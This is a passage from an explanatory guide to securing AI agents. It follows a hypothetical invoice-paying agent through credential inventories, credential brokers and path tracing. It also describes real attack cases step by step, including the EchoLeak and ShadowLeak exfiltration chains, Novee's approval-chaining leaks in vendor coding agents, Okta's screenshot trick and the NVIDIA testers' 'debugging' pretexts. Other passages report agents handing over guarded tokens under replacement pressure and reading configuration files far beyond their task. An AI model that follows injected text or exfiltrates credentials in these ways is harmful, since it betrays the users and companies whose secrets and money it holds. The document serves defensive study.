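Not every older fix worked as well as the parameterised query. Processors can mark each region of memory as either writable or executable, so that data an attacker writes there cannot run as a program, but attackers got around this by reusing code already in memory. "Never" is also a prediction, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a useful model that provably separates instructions from data.

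Even if someone did, strict separation might make agents less useful. An agent that follows a tool's manual is following instructions it found in data. If an invoice includes an instruction to quote a reference number with the payment, the invoice agent should follow it. It is hard to let the invoice determine the reference number without also letting it determine who gets paid.

So the failure itself is old, but with current models there is no reliable way to remove it. This is a difference of kind.

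### The confused deputy

The older comparison is with the confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority because someone who lacks that authority tricks it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an episode from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to files in its own directory because it recorded statistics there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

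Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to indicate which it was using. The code was originally correct and became wrong only when the compiler received the extra permission. Similarly, an agent that has read mail safely for a year can go wrong once it gets a bank token.

The invoice agent fits the pattern. The fraudster has no authority to spend the company's money, but the agent does, and the fraudster's email gets the agent to spend it. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), agents like OpenClaw make outgoing calls with a single shared set of credentials. An outside service, such as the bank, can therefore identify the agent but can't tell whether the user or a line in a document prompted the call.

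Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The user would have no capability for the billing file to pass on, and knowing that file's name would no longer be enough to make the compiler write to it.

Capabilities help only partly with agents. Hardy's compiler still has to choose the right capability for each write, and it can do so because its fixed code sends statistics to the statistics file and debugging output wherever the user's capability points. If a model holds a capability to pay any account, which account it pays depends on a prompt that the fraudster helped to write. This is presumably why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike the classical kind, which developers can fix.

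He therefore recommends limiting the damage, and cites a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the company applied this rule literally, the invoice agent could not pay anyone after opening a supplier's email, so the company would have to separate the part that reads invoices from the part that pays them.

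The Confidential Computing Consortium also uses the term "confused deputy", for attacks in which one agent tricks another into sharing data. It blames the lack of authentication backed by attestation. But the compiler at Tymshare was genuine and the operating system had identified it correctly, so attestation would not have saved the billing records.

### Authority in natural language

A microservice accepts only certain requests in a fixed format, from callers with the right credentials. Forough and colleagues say that an agent's effective authority lies instead in its instructions and the conversation so far.

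For the invoice agent this is half true. The bank checks the token and enforces the limit of 50,000 euros a day, as it would for any other program. But the finer rule, "pay genuine invoices from approved suppliers", exists only in words. A payment of 4,200 euros to a fraudster breaks that rule but is well within the limit. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes the general problem of an agent that has legitimate access to a resource but acts against the user's intent.

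How much this matters depends on how varied the agent's tasks are. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps, which usually have a fixed set of functions, so their developers can decide in advance which permissions they need. A general-purpose agent gets new tasks in ordinary language, and each may require different permissions. Nobody has a reliable method for turning a sentence such as "do not share sensitive data" into a rule that software can enforce. Using a second language model as a guard doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker can try to manipulate that model too.

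The invoice agent is closer to the Android app. Ordinary code can check, without relying on the model, that the account number matches the supplier database and that the amount matches an order. This agent differs from a microservice in degree, and the difference grows as the agent's job becomes more open-ended.

These checks have to run at the moment of payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent may check a permission at step one and act on it at step five, when it is out of date. Systems engineers have long called this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, but agent frameworks rarely repeat the check.

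### State that accumulates

According to Forough and colleagues, microservices store little or clearly bounded data between requests, whereas agents build up conversation histories, searchable document stores and fine-tuned additions to the model, often without a set limit. The Confidential Computing Consortium similarly contrasts agents with traditional software, "where data is transient".

This is the weakest of the four claims. Companies kept years of sensitive data in mail servers and accounting databases long before they had agents, and the survey itself cites earlier research on confidential databases as a model for protecting agents' memory. Its main example, LeftoverLocals, doesn't support the claim because that attack read only data recently left in GPU memory, not data accumulated over months.

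An agent's memory is more dangerous than ordinary file storage because the harness copies stored text back into the prompt, where it can steer the model. This is the same failure to separate instructions from data, with a delayed effect. As the memory grows, existing threats get worse, but no new ones appear: an operator can steal more, and an outsider's false entry has more time to do harm.

### Intent that gets lost in delegation

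In the survey's account of microservices, service A calls service B with a token that carries exactly the permissions A received. Agents instead pass on the user's purpose as text, which each of them may misread or alter. No standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user authorised. Attestation can show which code ran at each step, but not whether the agents preserved the user's purpose.

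The account overstates how well ordinary software keeps track of whose authority it is using. Tymshare's compiler had more authority than the user who ran it, and its request to the operating system didn't record whose authority it was using. Agents can also pass limited tokens to one another, much as microservices do. In how they handle permissions, agents again differ from ordinary software only in degree.

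Approved code and authentic messages do not guarantee that an agent is acting for a legitimate purpose. A microservice that receives a request to look up a supplier carries out a fixed operation, while an agent has to interpret the request along with everything else in its prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that asks for a refund because an attachment told it to. That agent is a confused deputy, and so is an agent that grants the refund because a fellow agent requested it. In the invoice example, a forged document leads the second agent to report that a supplier is sound, and the invoice agent relies on that answer and pays. Both agents run approved code, and every message between them is authentic. This problem differs in kind from those of ordinary software and has the same cause as prompt injection.

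### How far the old defences go

If the missing separation is the only thing that is new, much of the older security toolkit should still work. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) makes this case in detail. It treats the model as an operating system treats a user, who may be careless or deceived and whose every request needs checking. The harness does the checking, like the kernel, the core of an operating system.

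They examined four popular agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put trusted and untrusted text into a shared context and enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. An operating system avoids both mistakes by giving each program its own memory and isolating the code that grants access from the programs that request it. Pirch and colleagues suggest an equivalent for agents, in which each tool call gets a fresh context with only the data it needs. For the invoice agent, the step that fills in the account number would then receive the supplier record but not the email.

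This would not stop the model from being fooled, but it would limit what a fooled model could do. It would not protect against the operator, since Pirch and colleagues exclude attackers who control the hardware or have direct access to the host. The company would need both this and the TEE.

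## List the agent's credentials and keep them out of the model's reach

The most expensive attacks on the map target the bank token. The operator would have to copy it, while the fraudster can either copy it or get the agent to use it. The possible loss depends on which credentials the agent can reach and what each one permits. The company can work that out before it knows how an attacker would get in, so the next step is to list the credentials and their permissions.

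### The inventory

Start with the harness's list of tools and ask which credential each tool uses. Starting with the company's password manager would miss the credentials that nobody put there. For each one, record five things:

1. Where it is, including every copy.
2. Who can read it. This covers people and programs, and also whether the model can get the harness to read it.
3. What it permits, meaning everything the other system would accept from its holder, even if the agent never does most of it.
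4. How long it lasts.
5. How to revoke it, who can do so and how long that takes.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) adds an owner to its version of this list. That is worth copying, because somebody has to respond when a token leaks.

The first entry usually takes the longest. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), an audit of a healthcare company's agents found credentials in start-up scripts, in project files and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. Agent software can also save copies itself. When a developer approves a command in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command to a settings file, including any password in it. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 of these files in public on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets, according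 to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. Common scanning tools missed many of the secrets because a password typed into a command looks like any other word.

For the third entry, testing the credential is better than trusting its description. If the password for the supplier database also allows changes, a hijacked agent could replace a supplier's account number and then make a payment that matches the database. If the database sends its password-reset links to the mailbox the agent reads, the mailbox token also gives access to the database.

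The fourth and fifth entries matter because attackers are now very fast. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes attackers who stole 53 planted keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, and tried to use each one within ten seconds. Microsoft disclosed a case in November 2026 in which an attacker's AI agent found an application's secret on GitHub, signed in with it and began copying data from a key vault. The whole sequence took five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). Owners are much slower. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that Truffle Security found 88% of the leaked AWS keys it tested still worked.

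A short token lifetime helps when a copy turns up months later in a backup or an old version of a file. It does little against a thief who needs only ten seconds to use the token, so the company also has to limit what the token permits.

For the invoice agent, the first version of the inventory might look like this (the entries are illustrative):

| Credential | Where it is | Who can read it | What it permits | How long it lasts | How to revoke it |
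|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Variable in the virtual machine | The harness and any code it runs | Reading all incoming mail | No expiry | Mail administrator, minutes |
| Supplier database | Configuration file and its backup | The harness, and anyone with the backup | Looking up suppliers and their payment details | No expiry | Database administrator, an hour |
| Bank interface | Variable in the virtual machine, and the company's own server | The harness and two administrators | Paying any account, up to 50,000 euros a day | One year | Call to the bank, in office hours |
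| Second agent | Variable in the virtual machine | The harness and any code it runs | Sending suppliers to check and reading the answers | 24 hours | Its operator, minutes |

An agent that calls a model over the internet needs another row for the model provider's key. Many services also issue both an access token that expires within an hour or so and a refresh token that can obtain new access tokens for months. An inventory that lists only the access token greatly understates the risk.

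The bank token is the main concern in the table, and the company could keep it in three places. We can compare them by following the payment of a 1,200-euro invoice that the company has already approved.

### In the model's input

The easiest way to give an agent a credential, such as a bank token, is to write it into the standing instructions. The model then outputs a payment request with the amount, the supplier's account number and the token, and the harness sends all three to the bank.

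The payment works, but the token is now in many places. The harness resends the history with every call, so the token is in every prompt of the run, in the model's output and probably in the logs. Kenney and colleagues also list conversation history, memory stores, generated code and error messages as places where credentials can end up. Most of these are designed to keep text, so it is hard to be sure afterwards that every copy is gone.

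A fraudster needs only one way to get the model to repeat the token. The invoice agent can't send email, but it can fill in the reference field of a bank transfer. If it paid the fraudster one euro with the token as the reference, the token would appear on the fraudster's bank statement.

If another company runs the model, that company receives the token too. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security firm Dragos put canary tokens into two million prompts. These are fake credentials and links that no legitimate system would use, so anyone who tries one must have seen the prompt. The experiment revealed breaches at three AI providers. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred fake AWS keys, tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests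 with them. Some providers also ignored a setting meant to stop them from storing prompts.

The invoice agent's model runs in the company's own TEE, so no model provider sees its prompts. But any credential in a prompt passes through the tokenizer, so the operator may still be able to reconstruct at least part of it.

Telling the model to keep the token secret is not reliable. Researchers at AE Studio had coding agents repair a faulty service while guarding a secret token, and gave them access to a forum where other agents had the solution but demanded the token first. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that the agents gave the token away in 15% of 181 runs, compared with 2% on ordinary forums. The choice of model made a large difference, and GPT-6.1-Sol refused in all 50 of its trials. But 50 trials without a leak are still compatible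 with a leak in one run in twenty, which is far too many for a bank token.

### In a file or variable that the harness can read

Passwords are usually kept in a configuration file or an environment variable, which is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In this example, the token is in an environment variable, and the model outputs only the amount and the account number. The harness reads the token from the variable, adds it to the request and sends the request to the bank, so in a normal run the token never enters a prompt.

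This is sound practice for ordinary programs. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* explains why it fails for many agents. If the agent has a tool for running commands, the model can output `printenv`, which prints all the environment variables. The harness appends the result to the prompt, like any tool result, and the token is in the model's input from then on.

The invoice agent has no such tool yet, but suppose a developer adds one to convert scanned invoices into text. Three of the four credentials would then be within the model's reach, even though nobody had moved any of them. The fourth would be too if the tool could open the configuration file. The company therefore has to revisit the second entry of the inventory whenever the list of tools changes.

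Credentials can leak this way without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read far more than it needed, including entire configuration files across 10 sessions, and leaked live production passwords.

### How testers got secrets out

NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks the company's systems in order to find their weaknesses, assessed a range of agents over six months. When an agent turned out to be exploitable, the team typically saw the same failures:

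- Anyone on the internal network could talk to the agent, even if it held one particular user's credentials.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited which outside addresses the agent could connect to.
- The agent could read secrets in plain text.

The team found tokens in code repositories, configuration files, environment variables and shell history. Command-line tools were a particular problem because they save credentials in predictable places.

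Limits on outgoing connections slowed the testers down because they could no longer connect to the machine directly and had to work through the agent. They still got credentials out by leading the agent, one harmless-looking step at a time, to display them in the chat. Claiming to be "debugging" or to be administrators often helped. The post describes patterns but gives no rates, so a company can't use it to estimate how likely its own agent is to fail. But it does show that credentials need to be kept out of the model's reach even when outgoing connections are limited.

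The identity company Okta ran a similar test on the agent OpenClaw. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) reports several leaks, with results that varied a lot by model and wording.

In the most striking case, the agent had to fill in an inquiry form on the website of a fictional pie business. It entered all its stored credentials in the email field, including passwords and a GitHub access token, although nobody had asked for them. The model was dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model without the usual safety training. Few companies would give that model a bank token, so this case is weak evidence about the invoice agent.

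The tests with stronger models are more relevant. In one, the testers assumed that an attacker had taken over the owner's account on Telegram, the messaging service through which the owner controlled the agent. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had full access to the owner's computer. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker requested a login token but told the agent not to show it in Telegram, because that would be a security risk. The agent agreed and displayed it in a window on the computer instead.
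2. The attacker reset the agent, which erased the conversation.
3. The attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent it to the Telegram chat with the token in the picture.

This attack relies on a strong assumption, that the attacker already controls the owner's account. Even so, neither request looks dangerous on its own, and a filter that searches outgoing text for tokens would have missed a token in a picture. In another test, the agent disclosed a refresh token for a Gmail account and then warned that the token should be revoked.

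Some models did resist, especially after repeated attempts. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws*, Kirk says an attacker has to work "long and slow" to trick an agent. Okta sells tools for managing agents' access, and NVIDIA cites its own OpenShell as an example of a secure isolated environment for agents, so both have an interest in the problem. But they independently concluded that an agent should never have a lasting secret within its reach, and that advice doesn't depend on either product.

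### Behind a credential broker

A credential broker is a separate service that attaches the credential to an approved request, so the agent never receives the credential. *Caging the Agents* describes the simplest version, in which a small program runs next to each agent and holds all of that agent's keys. The agent sends its request to this program, which adds the key, forwards the request and returns the response. The program also limits how often the agent may make requests, which addresses it may reach and how much data it may send.

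A research prototype described by Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, checks much more. Fitted to the invoice agent, a payment would go through these steps:

1. The harness opens a session with the broker. The broker asks the operating system which program is calling, so that another program can't pose as the agent.
2. The harness requests a capability, which here means permission for one kind of action. It refers to the bank token by name and states the limits: a payment request, to this bank, at this address, in this format.
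3. The broker compares the request with the company's policy. It can grant the capability, refuse it or demand extra approval. If it grants it, the harness receives a handle that works only in this session.
4. The model outputs the payment of 1,200 euros, and the harness passes it to the broker with the handle, a sequence number, a random number and the time. The broker refuses if the handle has expired or reached its quota of calls, or if it has seen the same message before.
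5. The broker checks the destination, the size and the format of the payment. If everything fits, it attaches the bank token and sends the request itself.
6. The broker removes any credentials from the bank's answer before returning it, and adds an entry to a log that reveals later tampering.

CapSeal restricts where the agent can send a request and what the request can contain, which a program that only forwarded traffic would not do. However, a format check only confirms that the amount is a number and the account number has the right form. To limit the payment to 1,200 euros and one supplier, the company has to write that rule into the policy.

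CapSeal also handles SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. The broker runs the command itself, after checking the remote machine's key in case somebody has redirected the connection. It doesn't provide signatures for the agent to use, because it would be hard to control what the agent did with them.

### What the tests of brokers found

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines in which the agent held the secret directly. They used scripted scenarios, with real network requests to local servers. When a prompt tried to extract the key for a web service, both baselines leaked it every time and CapSeal never did.

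This result is unsurprising, because an agent can't print a key it doesn't have. The test confirms that the prototype doesn't leak the key by accident. Since the scenarios were scripted, the test doesn't measure how often a real agent would give a key away. Even the baselines leaked nothing in the SSH scenarios.

The second part of the test measured whether the agent could use a credential outside its permissions, such as to call the wrong server. Neither CapSeal nor the baselines allowed any such calls, so this result can't show that CapSeal prevents misuse. The reported confidence intervals imply about 100 trials for each figure.

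CapSeal added 0.149 milliseconds to a typical web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to produce its output.

Kenney and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product made by their employer, Corvic. They ran the tests in their own account on 27 September 2026. For each outside service, the product stores the address and credential in a record called a connector. The agent's code can read only the connector's name. When the code calls the service, the platform adds the credential where the code can't read it.

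They ran two experiments with 16 checks, fixed the expected result of each check in advance, and got the expected result every time. In one experiment, the code called GitHub without any credential of its own, and GitHub responded as if the code had logged in. The code then searched 20 environment variables, 12 files where credentials often end up and its own outgoing request, but didn't find the credential. It also called three services that send back whatever they receive, and none of them had received the credential. Calls to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a login, so the platform hadn't sent the GitHub credential there either.

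The successful call to GitHub is important because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed most of the other checks. The other connector, for an economic data service, didn't work because the vault sent the key in a header and the service requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but a company that moves its keys into a vault still has to test every connection.

The vendor's sixteen checks are good evidence that the basic mechanism works, but they show little beyond that. Kenney and colleagues say the study is not a certification. They didn't test what happens if a service redirects the request to another address, or if an attacker takes over the service. Both are obvious ways to get at a credential that the platform attaches automatically.

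The study also tested a looser restriction than CapSeal's, under which the credential can go only to the right address. This stops a fraudster from having it sent elsewhere, but a fraudulent payment request also goes to the right address, the company's own bank. For the invoice agent, the broker has to check the request's contents as well as its destination.

### What a hijacked run can cost

If the fraudster gains control of a run, for example through an instruction hidden in an invoice, they can make the agent use the full bank token to pay any account, up to the bank's limit of 50,000 euros a day. If they also copy the token, they can keep taking money until somebody revokes it, which according to the inventory requires a phone call in office hours. A theft that starts on Friday evening could therefore cost 150,000 euros over three days before the bank opens on Monday.

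The agent could instead hold a scoped token, which is a credential limited to certain actions, objects, amounts or times. In this case, the token permits a single payment of at most 1,200 euros to the account of the supplier whose invoice the company approved. A hijacked run could pay out at most 1,200 euros, and only to a supplier the company already owes. The fraudster would get nothing unless they controlled that account.

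The limit holds only under certain conditions:

- The token must work once. If it is valid for an hour without a limit on the number of payments, the agent can pay the 1,200 euros again and again until it reaches the daily limit.
- The amount and the account number must come from the approved invoice and the supplier database. If the service that issues the token takes them from the model's output, the fraudster can choose them.
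- The agent must not be able to collect many tokens at once. With 30 approved invoices of 1,200 euros each, a hijacked run that could request all the tokens could pay out 36,000 euros. The money would go to the right suppliers, but perhaps weeks early.

If a bank doesn't offer tokens this narrow, the broker can keep the full token and enforce the same limits on the agent's requests. The agent is then as restricted as it would be with a narrow token, but anyone who breaks into the broker gets a token worth 50,000 euros a day. In Kenney and colleagues' threat ratings, the vault cuts the risk from secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk from over-privileged connectors only from 20 to 15. These ratings are the team's own estimates, but the difference makes sense because storing a token more safely doesn't change which requests the bank will accept with it.

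*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that issues narrow tokens without the bank's help. Anyone can add restrictions to a token but nobody can remove them, so an agent can pass on less authority than it has but never more. The broker is about 160 lines of Python and checks each call without consulting a model. In tests, four attacks, including the theft of a token, succeeded without the broker and failed with it.

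### Where the broker should run

A TEE hides the bank token from the operator, but the harness runs inside the TEE, so the processor decrypts the token whenever the harness reads it. The processor can't distinguish a read for a real payment from one requested by a hijacked model. Forough and colleagues note that isolating memory doesn't stop a prompt-injected agent from leaking data through its outputs or tool calls.

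With the agent in its confidential virtual machine, the three placements compare as follows:

| Where the token is | Can the operator read it? | Can a hijacked run reveal it? | Can a hijacked run misuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's input | Not from memory, but perhaps in part through the tokenizer | Yes | Yes |
| In a file or variable | Not from memory, nor from an encrypted disk | Yes, if a tool can read files or run commands | Yes |
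| Behind a broker | Depends on where the broker runs | No, unless the broker has a flaw | Yes, for any request the broker permits |

If the broker runs on an ordinary rented machine, the machine's operator can read the token, and the company loses the protection it gained from the TEE. If the broker runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, a hijacked agent that can run code with enough privileges may be able to read the broker's memory. CapSeal assumes that no attacker has full control of the machine it runs on, so it doesn't cover either case. The broker therefore belongs on a server that the company controls or in its own TEE, which receives the bank token only after attestation. Jin and colleagues propose a broker in a TEE but don't test one.

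Even a well-placed broker can only apply the rules it has. Suppose the fraudster gets a false account number into the supplier database before the company approves the invoice. The harness requests the payment, and the broker confirms that the amount and account match the approved record and attaches the token. The fraudster receives 1,200 euros without seeing the token. Kenney and colleagues recommend that a person approve every transfer, but that would help here only if the person verified the account number without relying on the database, for example by phoning the supplier.

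## Trace how outside text reaches a privileged action

To find the routes by which false data and hidden instructions can reach the bank, the analyst traces text through the agent, from every place an outsider can write to every action that can do harm.

### How to trace a path

1. Mark the sources. A source is any text that reaches the prompt and that an outsider can write, wholly or in part. Go through everything the harness puts into a prompt and ask who could have written it.
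2. Mark the secrets, meaning everything the agent can read that the company would not publish.
3. Mark the exits. An exit is any channel by which data can leave, including channels nobody built for that purpose, such as a web request with data in its address. Also mark the privileged actions, such as a payment, which do harm even if no data leaves.
4. Assume that the model outputs whatever the author of a source would like. Look for paths from a source to a privileged action, and for paths on which a source can get a secret to an exit.
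5. For each path, write down what would stop it. A fixed rule in ordinary code can close a path. A filter or a well-trained model only makes the attack less likely to work, so the path stays open and the company needs to know how often attacks get through.

In step 4, the analyst makes the same pessimistic assumptions about the model as in the map of attackers, so as not to leave out the paths that matter when a model fails.

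Outside text reaches the invoice agent most obviously through the email and its attachments. It also arrives through the second agent's reports, which draw on documents that outsiders wrote, and through the record of past invoices, which contains text from old emails. The supplier database is another source if suppliers enter their own details.

The secrets include the rest of the mailbox, every supplier's prices and payment details, and the company's rules for approving invoices. They include the credentials only if those are not yet behind a broker.

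The ways data can leave are easier to miss. One is the reference field of a payment, which in a European bank transfer holds up to 140 characters, enough for several account numbers. A question to the second agent also carries text out of the virtual machine. If the harness opens emails as web pages, it may also send requests for images to addresses that the sender chose.

Joining these up gives paths such as the following:

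| Source | What the outsider wants | Where the path ends | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice email | Payment to a false account | Bank payment | Code that takes the account number only from the supplier database |
| Invoice email | Another supplier's prices | Reference field of a payment | Code that accepts only the invoice number as a reference |
| Invoice email | Contents of other emails | Question to the second agent | A form with fixed fields instead of free text |
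| Invoice email | Any data in the prompt | Address of an image | A harness that never loads remote images |
| Second agent's report | Approval of a fraudulent supplier | Bank payment | A list of suppliers that only a person can extend |

A TEE closes none of these paths.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers an employee's questions using the emails and files the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found that an outsider could use it to steal internal data by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack on the basis of Aim Labs' disclosure. The data took this route:

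1. The outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, and Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let them through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put them all into the same prompt.
3. The model's answer contained a link to an image, with internal data in the link's address. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but its filter did not recognise this way of writing one.
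4. The employee's software tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request. The service fetched the attacker's address, and the data appeared in the attacker's server log.

The attack is called zero-click because the employee only had to use Copilot as usual, without opening the email or clicking on anything. The attacker also wrote in the email that Copilot should not mention the email, so the answer gave no hint of where the instruction came from.

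The data left through the software that displayed Copilot's answer. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so an analyst who listed only its tools would have found no way for data to leave. Three defences along the path each let the data through because of a gap that looked minor by itself.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak as one of the incidents that make such threats "operational rather than hypothetical". That is fair if "operational" means that the attack worked on a product in use, but nobody is known to have lost data to EchoLeak.

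A TEE would not have changed the outcome, because the attacker never needed to read protected memory. Even if Microsoft had run all of Copilot in TEEs and every customer had verified the attestation, the genuine software would still have put the email and the documents into one prompt, and the employee's computer would still have loaded the image.

Researchers found a similar path in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. In the ShadowLeak attack, a hidden instruction in an email led the agent to collect data from the inbox and open a URL containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its own network. To block or detect such a request, a company has to limit or monitor outgoing connections where the agent runs.

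### Coding agents in their makers' own repositories

EchoLeak needed flaws in three filters, but the leaks found by Elad Meged of the security company Novee arose mainly from how one approval led to the next. He tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that run automatically in a repository, the shared store of a software project's code. These agents start work when somebody files a bug report, which anyone can do in a public repository.

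Underhill (2026) writes in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that the flaws were in the vendors' own repositories, in their default configurations, and that a single malicious report could be enough to exploit them. The details below come from *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, an attendee's notes on Meged's talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2026.

Anthropic's agent leaked secrets in three different ways, each found after Anthropic had fixed the one before:

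- The harness checked the text of a version-control command for 23 kinds of problem and approved it. The version-control program then treated part of that text as the name of another program and ran it.
- The harness approved more than 40 commands automatically because they only read data. A separate, shorter list restricted such commands to the project's folder. A command that was on the long list but missing from the short one could read any file, including the one that held the secrets. A reporting feature then published the result.
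- After Anthropic closed that output, the agent could still fetch pages from about 98 approved websites without asking. One of them was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish and a public counter shows how often a file has been downloaded. The attacker published a set of files and got the agent to fetch particular ones. The counters showed which, and that spelled out the secret.

In this last case, no data went to the attacker's server, and a list of approved websites could not have caught the attack. The agent was allowed to read a file and to fetch documentation. "Neither decision is wrong alone", Meged says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*.

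Google's agent ran in a process with the secrets removed from its environment variables. But the parent process still held them, and the agent could read the parent's variables. Google had also configured a list of permitted commands, but the harness checked it only when registering a tool, not when running a command.

OpenAI's workflow had two stages that shared a folder. The first read the bug report, and the second held a token and applied a label. Between them, ordinary code checked the first stage's answer. The attacker's text could get the first stage to write a file that the second stage loaded as instructions. The code checked only the answer, so it missed the harmful text in the file.

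A confidential virtual machine would have enclosed the agent, the secrets and the faulty approval code together, so all three leaks from Anthropic's agent would still have worked. In OpenAI's case, the file appeared after the measurements were taken, so the attestation would have been the same with or without it. In Google's case, a narrower TEE, with the secrets in one program and the agent outside it, could have stopped the agent from reading them, but so could a credential broker on another machine, with no special hardware.

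The vendors fixed the flaws, and Google redesigned how its agent decides what to trust. But Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

For other agents, Meged recommends listing everything the harness marks as safe, finding which component acts on that label, and checking whether the component has more power than was assumed when the label was applied. He also recommends reading the default settings in the software itself, since the documentation may not mention them.

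In the invoice agent, "checked" is such a label. The second agent might attach it to a supplier after confirming that the firm exists. The invoice agent might then treat the label as permission to pay the account number on the invoice, which nobody has checked.

### How often attacks succeed

Once the company has identified the paths that stay open, it needs to know how well the model resists text that arrives on them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. It depends on the attacker's skill, how many attempts they get and which safeguards are on.

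Testing a defence only against a fixed set of known attacks tends to overstate how well it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The most detailed figures from a developer are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. A system card is the safety report that accompanies a new model. These results are for the model with extended thinking:

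| Test | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Using a browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | No attempts, no scenarios |

A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded. In the coding and computer tests, the safeguards were probes that check tool call results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test added a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

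These rates are low and have fallen fast. The previous model, Opus 4.8, failed in 31.5% of attempts in the browser test without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, in every injection test it reports.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than the headline The Decoder based on it suggests, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic ran the test itself, in its own product, and even if all 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.2%. The coding result has a different weakness. Its attack tool was trained against earlier models and used unchanged on Opus 5, so someone who adapted it to Opus 5 might do better.

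Anthropic, by contrast, argues that the tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact set-up and risks detection with every attempt. Both points partly apply to the invoice agent, though a fraudster can learn a lot about how a company pays its invoices by being one of its suppliers.

Comparisons between developers are less reliable. Anthropic also ran 1,130 attacks that people devised in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker given 15 attempts would have a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks were fixed in advance, and the other companies' models may have had extra safeguards on.

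OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which it says scored 97.13% on defense against attacks hidden in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Without the number of attempts, a buyer can't compare this score with Anthropic's results. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that the developers also used different tests.

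Independent tests with adaptive attackers are rarer. A team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm trained small models to resist injection with a method called PIPETTE. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts. The team also picked 40 tasks that simple attacks had broken on an unprotected model, and attackers who could rewrite their text around 250 times broke up to 10% of them. The first figure is a share of attempts and the second is a share of tasks, but a buyer who saw only the first would underestimate the risk from adaptive attackers.

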